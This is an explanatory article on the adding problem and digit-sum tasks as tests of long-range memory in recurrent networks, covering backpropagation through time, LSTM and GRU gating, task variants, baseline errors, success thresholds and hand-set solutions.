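# The adding problem and digit-sum tasks as tests of long-range memory in recurrent networks

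## Recurrent networks and credit assignment

A recurrent network is a neural network that reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a fixed-size vector, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Researchers have applied these networks to speech, translation and text, where the right output can depend on something much earlier in the input. The adding problem and the digit-sum tasks test the ability to use such distant information in isolation. In the adding problem, the network reads a long list of random numbers, two of which are marked, and must output the sum of the marked numbers at the end. In a digit-sum task, it reads a list of digits, sometimes as images, and must output their total. A few lines of ordinary code would solve either task, but both are hard for a recurrent network because the sequence is long and the network receives a correction only after the last step.

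Hochreiter and Schmidhuber posed the adding problem in the 1990s, in *LSTM can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems*, after finding that randomly guessing weights solved several existing benchmarks faster than the published learning algorithms did. Transformers, which do not depend on a state carried from step to step, have since taken over much of the work of recurrent networks, although the textbook chapter *Recurrent Neural Networks* still counts recurrent networks among the standard sequence models. Researchers still use the adding problem. In *Gate Initialisation versus Recurrent Dropout and Zoneout in Learning Long Dependencies*, Kholodniak and Prokhorov (2026) divided a grid of 720 training runs between the adding problem and a task of recalling one symbol after a delay.

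Their version draws each number between 0 and 1 and places one mark in each half of the sequence. With seven steps, an example might look like this:

| Step | Number | Mark | Steps until the end | Total to hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1 | 5 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 4 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0 | 3 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

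The answer is 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5. The network receives only the number and mark columns, and it gives its answer after step 7. The fourth column shows each input's time lag, the number of steps between its arrival and when the training procedure scores its effect on the output. The first marked number has a lag of 5 and the second a lag of 2. Published experiments use sequences of hundreds of steps, so their lags also reach the hundreds.

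Learning these tasks depends on whether the network can hold the numbers until the end of the sequence and whether the error can reach the steps where the numbers arrived. A network with hand-set weights can hold the numbers perfectly, but training may still never find those weights.

### The hidden state

At step $t$ the network combines the hidden state from the step before, $h_{t-1}$, with the current input $x_t$:

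$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

In the simplest design, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *RNNs and LSTMs*, present it, the function $f$ multiplies the old state by one table of weights and the input by another, adds the results and passes them through a curve such as tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. A third table of weights, the readout, turns the state into an output:

$$h_t = g(U h_{t-1} + W x_t), \qquad y_t = V h_t$$

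For text, a further function turns $y_t$ into probabilities over words. The network uses the same $U$, $W$ and $V$ at every step and updates only $h_t$ as it processes the sequence, whatever its length.

In *CSC321 Lecture 15*, Grosse shows a recurrent network that adds its inputs using a single linear hidden unit, with every weight equal to 1. Given the inputs 2, −0.5, 1 and 1, it produces the running totals 2, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 as its hidden states. One hidden value is therefore enough memory for a digit-sum task when the weights are set by hand. The adding problem also requires the network to add only two of the numbers and ignore the others.

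The state has a fixed size and the sequence can have any length, so the state generally can't keep everything. The textbook chapter *Sequence Modeling* describes the hidden state as a "lossy summary" of the past and points out that the training criterion shapes what it keeps. A network trained to predict the next word may keep only what helps with the rest of the sentence. The most demanding case is a network trained to reproduce its whole input, which has to keep nearly everything. The sum tasks require much less storage because a single running total is enough, but that total has to be accurate.

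Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, used the same compression for language. One recurrent network read a phrase, and its last hidden state, a vector of 1,000 numbers, was the only information about the phrase that a second network had when generating the translation.

In theory, a recurrent network with a fixed-size state can compute anything a Turing machine can. *Sequence Modeling* cites a proof by Siegelmann and Sontag that 886 units are enough, but the proof assumes numbers of unlimited precision and does not show that training could find the weights.

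### Carrying the error backward

Training starts from a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output was. The next step is to compute each weight's gradient, which is how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight were raised slightly. This is difficult in a recurrent network because the network uses each weight at every step, and the loss may come long after most of those uses. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier inputs and computations were responsible for the loss.

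The standard method for assigning credit in a recurrent network is backpropagation through time. It unrolls the network into a chain with one copy for each time step, all sharing the same weights, and passes the error back along the chain. IEEE's *Backpropagation through time* gives a 1990 paper by Paul Werbos as the standard reference, and Jurafsky and Martin trace the idea to his 1974 work.

Three steps are enough to see it work. Take a digit-sum task with the digits 2, 1 and 3, so that the target is 6. The network has one hidden unit and no curve. Its input weight $w$ and readout weight $v$ both equal 1, but its recurrent weight $u$ is 0.5 instead of the correct 1. Going forward:

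$$h_1 = 2, \qquad h_2 = 0.5 \times 2 + 1 = 2, \qquad h_3 = 0.5 \times 2 + 3 = 4$$

The output is 4, which is 2 too low. With a loss of half the squared error, the error signal at the last state is 4 − 6 = −2; the minus sign means that a larger $h_3$ would have lowered the loss. To find the signal at step 2, multiply by the recurrent weight, because $h_2$ affected the output only through that weight. Do the same again for step 1:

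$$\delta_3 = -2, \qquad \delta_2 = 0.5 \times (-2) = -1, \qquad \delta_1 = 0.5 \times (-1) = -0.5$$

Each weight's gradient is a sum over the steps where the network used that weight. For the recurrent weight it is $\delta_2 h_1 + \delta_3 h_2 = -2 - 4 = -6$. For the input weight it is $\delta_1 \times 2 + \delta_2 \times 1 + \delta_3 \times 3 = -1 - 1 - 6 = -8$. Both gradients are negative, so training raises both weights.

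Raising the recurrent weight is right, but raising the input weight is a mistake. It comes mostly from the last digit, which contributes −6 of the −8 in the input weight's gradient even though the network had already counted that digit in full. Most of the error came from the first digit, which had faded from 2 to 0.5 by the end and so accounts for 1.5 of the missing 2. Yet the error signal that reaches step 1 is the weakest of the three, because the recurrent weight shrinks the error on the way back by the same factor as it shrank the digit on the way forward. Other sequences will later push the input weight down again, since only $u = 1$ with $wv = 1$ gets every sum right. The lag in this example is only two steps. At a lag of a hundred, a recurrent weight of 0.5 would leave practically nothing of the signal, which is the vanishing gradient problem.

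In *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) write the gradient for a network of any size as a sum of contributions, one for each earlier step $k$. Each contribution contains a product of factors that carries the error from the scored step back to step $k$, with one factor for each step in between. If the network uses a nonlinear activation function such as tanh, each factor also includes the function's slope at that step.

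The method also needs more memory as sequences get longer, because the training program must store every hidden state until the backward pass has used it. The steps have to run one after another. According to the textbook section *Backpropagation Through Time*, the first input in a text of a thousand tokens goes through about a thousand matrix products before it reaches the output, and the gradient needs another thousand. Practitioners therefore often stop the backward pass after a fixed number of steps. In a sum task, this can keep the gradient from reaching inputs that the network must add.

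### A loss at every step, or only at the end

The example had one loss, after the last digit. Text prediction works differently. A network that reads a sentence must predict the next word after every word it reads, and training minimises the average loss over all those predictions. In the linear network that *Backpropagation Through Time* works through, the error signal at step $t$ then has two parts:

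$$\delta_t = U^{\top}\delta_{t+1} + V^{\top} e_t$$

Here $e_t$ is the error of the output at step $t$, and the other term is the error propagated back from later steps. When the only loss is at the end, $e_t$ is zero at every earlier step, so the states there receive only what remains of the final error after propagation back to them.

Suppose the training procedure scored the running total after each of the digits 2, 1 and 3, with targets 2, 3 and 6. The network's outputs of 2, 2 and 4 would then be off by 0, −1 and −2. The signal at step 2 would be −1 − 1 = −2, where the first −1 is the error in that step's own output and the second is passed back from step 3. The signal at step 1 would be −1. Both signals would be twice as strong as before.

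Jurafsky and Martin give a sentence that contains both a short and a longer dependence: "The flights the airline was canceling were full." The singular "was" is easy to predict because "airline" comes immediately before it. The plural "were" depends on "flights", which appears four steps before the network must predict the verb, with a singular noun in between. A network that misses this agreement can still predict most of the sentence, and it has a loss to learn from at every word. In the adding problem, a network that does not retain the number at step 2 is missing one of the two numbers it must add, and the only loss comes at the end of the sequence.

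Long lags are not easy to learn even with a loss at every step. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, explain that the effect of long-term dependencies shrinks exponentially with length and is hidden by the effect of short-term ones. A text predictor can therefore improve for a long time using only local evidence. The sum tasks remove most of that evidence, which makes them useful tests of long-range memory but also means that results on them need not carry over to text.

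### Gates: the LSTM and the GRU

In the adding problem, the simple network faces a conflict unrelated to fading, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) describe in *Long Short-Term Memory* for a single unit that stores a value. The same input weight has to let in the 0.7 at step 2 and keep out the 0.1 and the 0.9 that follow, so training pulls it in opposite directions. The readout weight faces the same conflict, since it must retrieve the stored value at one step and keep it from disturbing the rest of the network at others. They addressed this with gates, which are learned multipliers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each step.

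Long short-term memory, or LSTM, splits the hidden state into two parts: a memory cell $c_t$, which does the storing, and a vector $h_t$, which the rest of the network sees. In its usual modern form the update is

$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)\\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g)\\
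c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, the $b$ terms are learned constants, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The candidate $g_t$ is the new content at this step, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it enters the memory cell. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old content stays, so a value of 1 keeps all of it. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell's content appears in $h_t$. In the version that Chung and colleagues used, the gates also take the memory cell as a direct input.

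On the seven-step example, a good setting is easy to describe. The forget gate stays at 1 throughout. The input gate opens at steps 2 and 5, where the mark is 1, and stays shut otherwise. The cell then follows the last column of the table, and the output gate opens at step 7. (The tanh curves bend large numbers, but a network can store its values at a small scale, where the curve is almost a straight line, and let the readout scale them up again.)

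The 1997 LSTM design had no forget gate. The cell kept its old content with a fixed weight of 1, which is the ideal forget gate setting for the adding problem. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins added the forget gate in 2000 because the cell's content could grow without limit on continual input, which has no marked end at which to reset the network.

The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, which Cho and colleagues introduced as a simpler relative of the LSTM, has no separate memory cell and only two gates. In the notation of Chung and colleagues, with constants left out:

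$$
\begin{aligned}
z_t &= \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1})\\
r_t &= \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1})\\
n_t &= \tanh(W x_t + U (r_t \odot h_{t-1}))\\
h_t &= (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot n_t
\end{aligned}
$$

The update gate $z_t$ sets the mixture of old state and new candidate. The reset gate $r_t$ sets how much of the old state goes into the candidate. When $r_t$ is near 0, the unit behaves as if the current input were the first of the sequence. Papers differ on which state the update gate multiplies. In the original paper by Cho and colleagues, and in PyTorch, $z_t$ multiplies the old state, so a gate near 1 keeps it.

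*Generalized Gated Recurrent Neural Networks for Nonlinear System Identification* (2026) describes how the LSTM and the GRU differ. The difference that matters most for sums is that the GRU ties writing to forgetting. When it adds a share of the candidate, it removes the same share of the old state. An LSTM can keep 0.7 in full and add 0.8 to it, whereas a GRU unit that adds 0.8 loses some of the 0.7 unless the candidate already contains it. The candidate can contain it because it is computed from the old state through the reset gate, so the GRU can still add, though slightly less directly.

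Chung and colleagues found that neither the GRU nor the LSTM was better in general. On raw speech recordings of 8,000 samples, the test loss was 0.88 for the GRU, 1.26 for the LSTM and 7.62 for a simple tanh network with about the same number of weights. On recordings of 500 samples, the loss was 2.70 for the LSTM, 3.59 for the GRU and 6.44 for the tanh network.

The gates affect the error signal as well as the memory. Along the memory cell's path, the error going back from step $t$ to step $t-1$ is multiplied by the forget gate's value $f_t$, which also multiplied the stored value on the way forward. If the forget gate stayed at 0.5 in the seven-step example, 1/32 of the number from step 2 would remain at step 7, and 1/32 of the error would return along that path. If the gate stayed at 1, both would pass through unchanged. In the GRU, $1 - z_t$ plays the role of $f_t$.

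## How the adding problem is built and scored

The original adding problem differs from the seven-step example in the range of the numbers, the placement of the marks and the scale of the answer. These details determine how long a network must hold each number and how small an error counts as success.

### The original task

In the version that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1996 and used again in 1997, each step supplies a pair: a random number between −1 and 1, and a marker. A program builds each sequence as follows:

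1. It draws a length at random between T and T + T/10, where T is the nominal length of the experiment.
2. It marks one of the first ten pairs by setting the marker to 1. The number in that pair is X₁.
3. It marks one of the first T/2 − 1 pairs that are still unmarked. The number in that pair is X₂.
4. It sets the markers of the first and last pairs to −1 and all the others to 0. If the first pair is itself a marked one, X₁ counts as 0.

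After the last pair the network must output

$$0.5 + \frac{X_1 + X_2}{4}$$

The sum lies between −2 and 2, so this formula scales it to between 0 and 1, the range of the network's output unit. If X₁ is 0.6 and X₂ is −0.2, the target is 0.6. A sequence counts as correct if the output is within 0.04 of the target.

The third step guarantees a long time lag. X₂ comes at step T/2 at the latest and the sequence has at least T steps, so the network must hold both numbers for at least T/2 steps. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber wanted this because many earlier methods had learned from short sequences and then generalised to long ones, which avoids learning across a long lag. They also wanted precise real-valued numbers, which made the task too hard to solve by random weight guessing.

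Their LSTM had four memory cells in two blocks, and the cells of a block shared one input gate and one output gate. That makes eight hidden units. Each had 11 incoming weights (two from the inputs, eight from the hidden units and a constant), and the output unit had five, for a total of 93. They trained on one freshly generated sequence at a time and stopped once the average training error was below 0.01 and the network had processed the latest 2,000 sequences correctly. They then tested it on 2,560 new sequences. The figures are means of ten trials:

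| T | Shortest lag | Training sequences needed | Wrong answers out of 2,560 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 74,000 | 1 |
| 500 | 250 | 209,000 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 853,000 | 1 |

The mean for T = 1,000 is higher than the number of sequences a typical run needed. The trials ranged from 370,000 to 2,020,000 sequences, and only three of the ten needed more than 700,000. Because the sequences also get longer, the total input grows much faster than the number of sequences, from about 8 million steps at T = 100 to about 900 million at T = 1,000.

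Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also deliberately made the task harder by giving every hidden unit and the output unit a bias, which tends to add small unwanted amounts to the memory cells at each step. Without a forget gate, these amounts could accumulate over hundreds of steps. To counter this, they initialized the biases of the two input gates at −3 and −6. This holds the gates at about 0.05 and 0.002, so almost nothing enters the cells until training opens the gates.

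Hochreiter and Schmidhuber did not compare the LSTM with any other trained network on the adding problem. They left out backpropagation through time because it had already failed on an easier task with lags of ten steps. They did try random guessing with various architectures, but it did not solve the adding problem in reasonable time. The results therefore show that an LSTM could learn the task, but the evidence against other trained networks comes from their failures on other tasks. Pascanu and colleagues later wrote, incorrectly, that the 1997 experiments went only up to 100 steps.

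### Later forms

Le, Jaitly and Hinton (2015), in *A Simple Way to Initialize Recurrent Networks of Rectified Linear Units*, used a simpler version in which the numbers lie between 0 and 1, the markers are 0 or 1, and the target is the plain sum of the two marked numbers. Neither their description of the task nor the one in *Recurrent Orthogonal Networks and Long-Memory Tasks* (2016) gives a rule for where the marked steps fall.

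The usual practice now is to put one mark in each half of the sequence, as Kholodniak and Prokhorov do. Arjovsky, Shah and Bengio (2016), in *Unitary Evolution Recurrent Neural Networks*, define this form for sequences of a fixed length T and place each mark at random within its half. They say their task closely follows the 1997 one, although they changed the range, the length rule, the placement and the target. Other recent examples include *ParaRNN* (2026), with lengths of 100 and 500, and *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), with lengths of 100 and 250.

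The variant of Pascanu and colleagues stays closer to the original. The length varies between T and 11T/10, the first mark falls in the first tenth of the sequence, and the second falls between there and the midpoint. The target is the sum divided by 2. With T = 100, the three forms produce these lags:

| Form | Sequence length | Lag of the first number | Lag of the second number | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
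| Original (1996/1997) | 100–110 | 90–109 | 50–109 | 0.5 + sum/4 |
| Both marks in the first half, plain markers | 100–110 | 90–109 | 50–99 | sum/2 |
| One mark in each half | 100 | 50–99 | 0–49 | sum |

In the original, "first" and "second" refer to the order in which the program draws the marks, and X₂ can occasionally arrive before X₁.

When one mark falls in each half of the sequence, the second number has an average lag of only about a quarter of the sequence, and it can arrive at the last step, when the network does not have to remember it. The first number still has a lag of at least T/2, so a network with a short memory cannot solve the task. But the second number gives the network the short-lag practice that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had excluded. The network can learn from it what a mark means, and then has to extend that to longer lags. If there is no placement rule, both marks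 fall in the second half in about a quarter of the sequences, and even the first number then has a short lag. A result at T = 500 on a later form is therefore weaker evidence of long memory than a result at T = 500 on the original.

### What a network scores without remembering

An error means little without a baseline. The usual one is the mean predictor, which ignores the input and always outputs the average target. A number drawn evenly from the range 0 to 1 has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/12. For two independent numbers both quantities add, so the sum has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1/6. A network that always answers $c$ has the expected squared error

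$$\mathbb{E}\big[(X_1 + X_2 - c)^2\big] = (c-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{6}$$

The mean squared error of always predicting a constant $c$ is smallest at $c = 1$, where it is 1/6, or about 0.167. Arjovsky and colleagues give this figure, and so does *Machine Learning on Sequential Data Using a Recurrent Weighted Average* (2017). Le and colleagues print 0.1767, which is probably a typing error. The caption to their results also lists root mean squared error as the objective, and on that scale the baseline would be 0.408.

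If the network retains only one of the two numbers, its best prediction is that number plus 1/2. Its mean squared error is then the variance of the other number, 1/12 or about 0.083, which is half the baseline error.

In the original task each number has a variance of 1/3, because the range is twice as wide. The sum has a variance of 2/3, and dividing it by 4 reduces the variance to 1/24, or about 0.042. Knowing one of the two numbers reduces it to 1/48. The rule for a marked first pair lowers the baseline slightly. If the program draws evenly from the first ten pairs, X₁ is 0 in a tenth of the sequences and the baseline is about 0.040.

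The baseline also changes if the number of marks does. In *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), the sequences have only 20 steps but the number of marked values varies at random from one sequence to the next. For numbers between 0 and 1, the error of the mean predictor is then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[n]}{12} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(n)}{4}$$

where $n$ is the number of marks. A network can remove the whole second term just by counting marks, without storing any of the values. If $n$ were 2 or 4 with equal chance, counting would cut the error from 0.5 to 0.25. A variable number of marks makes the adding harder, but beating the mean predictor is then weaker evidence that the network remembers numbers.

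### When a network counts as having solved the task

Researchers use two main kinds of threshold for success. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber required an absolute error below 0.04 on each sequence. Kholodniak and Prokhorov count a run as successful when the mean squared error on validation data falls below 0.01, which is 94% below the error from always predicting the mean. The two thresholds apply to targets on different scales. If Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's two numbers are rescaled to the range 0 to 1, their target is half the sum, so an absolute error on their scale doubles on the scale of the plain sum, and a squared error quadruples.

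| | Sum of two numbers from 0 to 1 | Original target | Sum of two numbers from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean predictor, squared error | 0.167 | 0.042 | 0.667 |
| One number known, squared error | 0.083 | 0.021 | 0.333 |
| Original tolerance, absolute error on each sequence | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Validation threshold, mean squared error | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.04 |

On the scale of the plain sum, a mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, which is larger than the original tolerance of 0.08. The original rule also applied to each of 2,000 consecutive sequences, not to their average. If the errors follow a bell curve around zero, a network that only just reaches 0.01 would get about 58% of sequences within the original tolerance, and missing only one in 2,560, as in the 1997 results, would require a mean squared error of about 0.0005. Pascanu and colleagues use a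 standard between these two, allowing errors of 0.04 or more on at most 1% of 10,000 test sequences. If their numbers run from 0 to 1, this corresponds to a mean squared error of about 0.001 on the plain-sum scale.

The 0.01 threshold is looser, but a run that reaches it must still be using both numbers, because a network that knows only one cannot get its error below 0.083. Beating the mean predictor shows only that a network has begun to use some of the information in the sequence, not that it can add. In the 2017 experiments with a recurrent weighted average, the plots mark this baseline with a dashed line, and the comparison with an LSTM is based on which network crosses it first.

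The scales are easy to mix up. cybertronai's *adding-problem*, a hobby reimplementation, uses the plain sum of numbers from −1 to 1 and treats the original 0.04 threshold as a mean squared error. By coincidence, this equals the 0.01 threshold converted to its scale. The write-up lists a simple tanh network as a failure at T = 100 because its error stopped at 0.071. Using only one number perfectly would give an error of 0.333, so this network was using both numbers but adding them imprecisely.

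The score also depends on how long training lasts and when the network is tested. Kholodniak and Prokhorov checked each run every 100 updates and stopped at the first result below 0.01, so a run can succeed because of one lucky measurement. On 4,096 new sequences, 243 of the 262 successful adding runs in their main grid stayed below the threshold, and the other 19 were just above it. At T = 200, none of their 35 LSTM runs with conventional starting weights succeeded within 5,000 updates, but all 35 did within 20,000. A failed run may therefore mean only that training ended too early. Single runs can also mislead. *ParaRNN* shows ten runs for each setting, and in two of the ten an ordinary LSTM had not converged after 60,000 iterations.

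### Learning one number at a time

Because knowing one number removes half of the error, a network can learn the task in stages. Suppose it has learned to pick out the marked numbers and gives weight $a$ to the first and weight $b$ to the second, so that its output is $1 + a(X_1 - \tfrac12) + b(X_2 - \tfrac12)$. Its expected squared error is

$$\frac{(1-a)^2 + (1-b)^2}{12}$$

The weights $a$ and $b$ appear in separate terms of the error, so raising $a$ towards 1 lowers the error whatever $b$ is. The network can therefore learn to use the first number correctly while still ignoring the second, or vice versa.

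Hochreiter and Schmidhuber contrast this with a delayed XOR problem, which they name as a weakness of their LSTM. XOR, or "exclusive or", is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. The network sees two such bits far apart in a noisy sequence and must give their XOR at the end. If it knows only the first bit, the answer is still 0 or 1 with equal chance, so its best guess is still 1/2 and its squared error is still 1/4. With the same kind of output as before, $\tfrac12 + a(x_1 - \tfrac12) + b(x_2 - \tfrac12)$, the expected error is

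$$\frac{1 + a^2 + b^2}{4}$$

Any weight on a single bit increases the error, so training pushes both weights back to zero. The error falls only when the network stores both bits and combines them correctly. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber call such a task non-decomposable. They made this point about the efficient version of their training method, which cuts off the error signal when it leaves a memory cell.

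The adding problem does have one hard step at the start. Before a network has learned to use the marker, it can only treat all the numbers alike. With one mark in each half, the best it can do is give each number a weight of 2/T, and its error is then

$$\frac{1}{6}\left(1 - \frac{2}{T}\right)$$

At T = 100, this error is only 2% below that of the mean predictor. Almost all of the improvement comes after the network learns that the marker matters, and it has to learn this from a very weak signal. This helps explain why the error can stay at the baseline for a long time and then fall quickly. Arjovsky and colleagues report that the simple networks of Le and colleagues needed more than a million iterations to start learning.

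A network can also get stuck between the stages. At T = 750, the LSTM of Arjovsky and colleagues beat the mean predictor but did not get close to zero error. Its output had a correlation of 0.991 with the first marked number. The correct sum would have a correlation of only about 0.71 with either number, so the LSTM was outputting almost nothing but the first. This is surprising because the second number is closer to the end and should be easier to learn. Arjovsky and colleagues attribute this to saturation of the hidden state, which could hardly store anything new after the first number.

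Transformers, like recurrent networks, can learn partial solutions. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) describes transformers that learn to output the sums of neighbouring pairs of numbers. The first output is just a copy of the first input, and this is the part they get right during the long stretch of training when the loss is flat.

### Multiplying instead of adding

An LSTM's memory cell adds new content to old content, so the adding problem suits its design unusually well. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber raised this objection themselves and tested a second task, in which the target is the product X₁ × X₂. The numbers lie between 0 and 1, and if the first pair is marked, X₁ counts as 1 instead of 0, so it doesn't affect the product. The task is otherwise built like the adding problem.

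The product of two such numbers has a mean of 1/4 and a variance of 7/144, so the mean predictor's squared error is about 0.049. A network that has stored only X₁ does best to answer X₁/2, which leaves an error of 1/36, or about 0.028. Storing one number therefore removes 43% of the error, compared with half in the adding problem, so this task can also be learned in stages. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber kept the tolerance of 0.04 but relaxed the stopping rule. They tested the network once when fewer than 140 of the latest 2,000 sequences were outside the tolerance, and again when fewer than 13 were. The LSTM also learned this task, but at T = 100 it needed more than six times as many sequences as for adding, even to meet the looser rule. Pascanu and colleagues also use a multiplication variant, which keeps their placement of the marks and replaces the sum with the product.

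## Storing two numbers and ignoring the rest

In the adding problem, a network must add the two marked numbers in a sequence, ignore the unmarked ones (the distractors) and remember the total until the end. Setting the weights by hand is a good way to see what this requires.

### One hidden unit is enough

Henaff, Szlam and LeCun give such weights in *Recurrent Orthogonal Networks and Long-Memory Tasks*. Their network has a single hidden unit. The recurrent weight, both input weights and the readout weight are all 1, and the network adds a constant of −1 to the input. A rectifier, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0, acts on the result before it reaches the hidden state. With $x_t$ for the number and $m_t$ for the mark,

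$$h_t = h_{t-1} + \max(0,\; x_t + m_t - 1)$$

The numbers lie between 0 and 1. For an unmarked number, $x_t - 1$ is never positive, so the rectifier returns 0 and the state does not change. For a marked number the 1 and the −1 cancel, and the state grows by exactly $x_t$. On the seven-step example:

| Step | Number | Mark | Number + mark − 1 | After the rectifier | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
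| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.9 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 | 1.5 |

The answer is exact for sequences of any length. If the numbers run from −1 to 1, as in the original task, the mark needs a weight of 2 so that a marked number doesn't come out negative after 1 is subtracted. The readout then has to subtract the extra 1 that each mark adds.

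The position of the rectifier matters. Most simple recurrent networks apply their curve to the sum of the input and the old state. With the same weights, the −0.9 at step 3 would then wipe out the stored 0.7, and the state would end at 0 instead of 1.5. A second unit fixes this. Schmidt, Koppe and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying nonlinear dynamical systems with multiple time scales and long-range dependencies*, give an exact solution in which one unit computes the filter and the other keeps the total:

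$$a_t = x_t + m_t - 1, \qquad b_t = b_{t-1} + \max(0,\; a_{t-1})$$

The total in $b$ lags one step behind the input, so it leaves out a number marked at the last step unless the network runs for one more step.

### Leaks

Suppose the recurrent weight is slightly off. A number with a time lag of $n$ steps then reaches the end multiplied by the $n$th power of that weight:

| Recurrent weight | Left after 50 steps | Left after 100 steps | Left after 500 steps |
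|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 61% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.999 | 95% | 90% | 61% |
| 0.9999 | 99.5% | 99% | 95% |
| 1.001 | 105% | 111% | 165% |

The readout can partly correct for the decay by scaling the state up, but it applies the same factor to every number, and the lags vary from sequence to sequence. For T = 500 with one mark in each half, a recurrent weight of 0.99 leaves a mean squared error of 0.133 even with the best readout, which is 80% of the mean predictor's error. With a weight of 0.999, the best readout reaches 0.006. That network would pass the common threshold of 0.01, although it loses between a fifth and two fifths of the first number by the end of the sequence. It would fail the original rule, because roughly three sequences in ten would miss the tolerance (0.08 on the scale of the plain sum).

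### Distractors

Without the rectifier, the unit adds up every number it reads, and no readout can then separate the answer from the distractors. The distractors contribute a variance of about T/12, compared with 1/6 for the answer. That is about 50 times as much at T = 100 and about 250 times as much at T = 500.

An LSTM's gates never close completely, but the filter need not be perfect. If a share $\varepsilon$ of each distractor gets through, and the readout subtracts the average of what leaks in, the remaining squared error is $\varepsilon^2 (T-2)/12$. Keeping this below 0.01 requires $\varepsilon$ to be at most 3.5% at T = 100 and 1.6% at T = 500. The permitted $\varepsilon$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$, whereas the permitted leak in the recurrent weight shrinks as $1/T$, so longer sequences tighten the requirement for holding the two numbers more than the requirement for filtering out the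 rest.

Learning to ignore distractors also takes time. In another task, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber trained an LSTM to remember one of two symbols for at least 1,000 steps while it read random distractor symbols. With 1,000 possible distractors, each appearing about once per sequence, the LSTM needed 49,000 training sequences. With only 50, each appearing about twenty times, it needed 203,000. They attribute the slowdown to frequent inputs repeatedly pushing the weights back and forth.

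### Drift

A network that stores the two numbers and filters out the rest well can still add a small unwanted amount at every step. An extra 0.001 per step adds up to 0.5 after 500 steps, about six times the original tolerance. If all sequences have the same length, the readout can subtract this drift as a constant, but lengths in the original task vary by up to a tenth, so part of the drift is unpredictable.

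In the 1997 LSTM, drift had a second cost. The rest of the network reads a memory cell through a squashing curve, which is almost flat for large values. Once a cell has drifted far from zero, its output hardly changes with its content, and almost no error signal gets back in. The nearly closed input gates, with biases of −3 and −6, prevent this early in training. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber drew the other starting biases at random between −0.1 and 0.1. For a cell with a bias of 0.1, ignoring all other inputs, the drift over 1,000 steps would be:

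| Starting bias of the input gate | Gate value | Drift of the cell after 1,000 steps | Slope of the output curve there, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 50 | practically 0 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 4.7 | 3% |
| −6 | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 98% |

A nearly closed gate also weakens the signals that train it to open. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber considered this effect negligible compared with the drift and found that the exact bias values hardly mattered.

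Random disturbances are harder to remove than a steady drift. A network that stores a yes or a no can pull a slightly disturbed state back to the nearer of two values. A stored real number can't be corrected this way, since 0.71 is as valid as 0.70. Disturbances with a standard deviation of only 0.005 per step would add up to about 0.11 after 500 steps. Schmidt and colleagues point out that any perfect integrator has this weakness and that experimenters have observed it in the neural integrators of animals.

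### Lines of resting states in trained networks

In the one-unit solution, every value of the state is a resting state, meaning the unit stays there until a marked number arrives. Neuroscientists call a continuous line of resting states a line attractor if nearby states move back onto it. The two-unit solution has one, because the filter unit loses its content after a single step while the other unit keeps its total. If the weights are slightly off, only a few resting states remain, and the state drifts slowly towards one of them.

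Schmidt and colleagues looked for such lines in networks trained on the adding problem. They had added a penalty to the loss that pushed half of the hidden units towards perfect storage, with a recurrent weight of 1 and no input from other units. At the resting points of the trained networks, they computed eigenvalues, the factors by which a small disturbance in a given direction grows or shrinks at each step. The largest eigenvalues were at or near 1, so disturbances in those directions barely grew or faded. In networks trained with an ordinary penalty on large weights, the largest eigenvalues were further from 1. Because the first penalty drives the weights towards this arrangement, the result is little evidence of whether networks would find a line without it.

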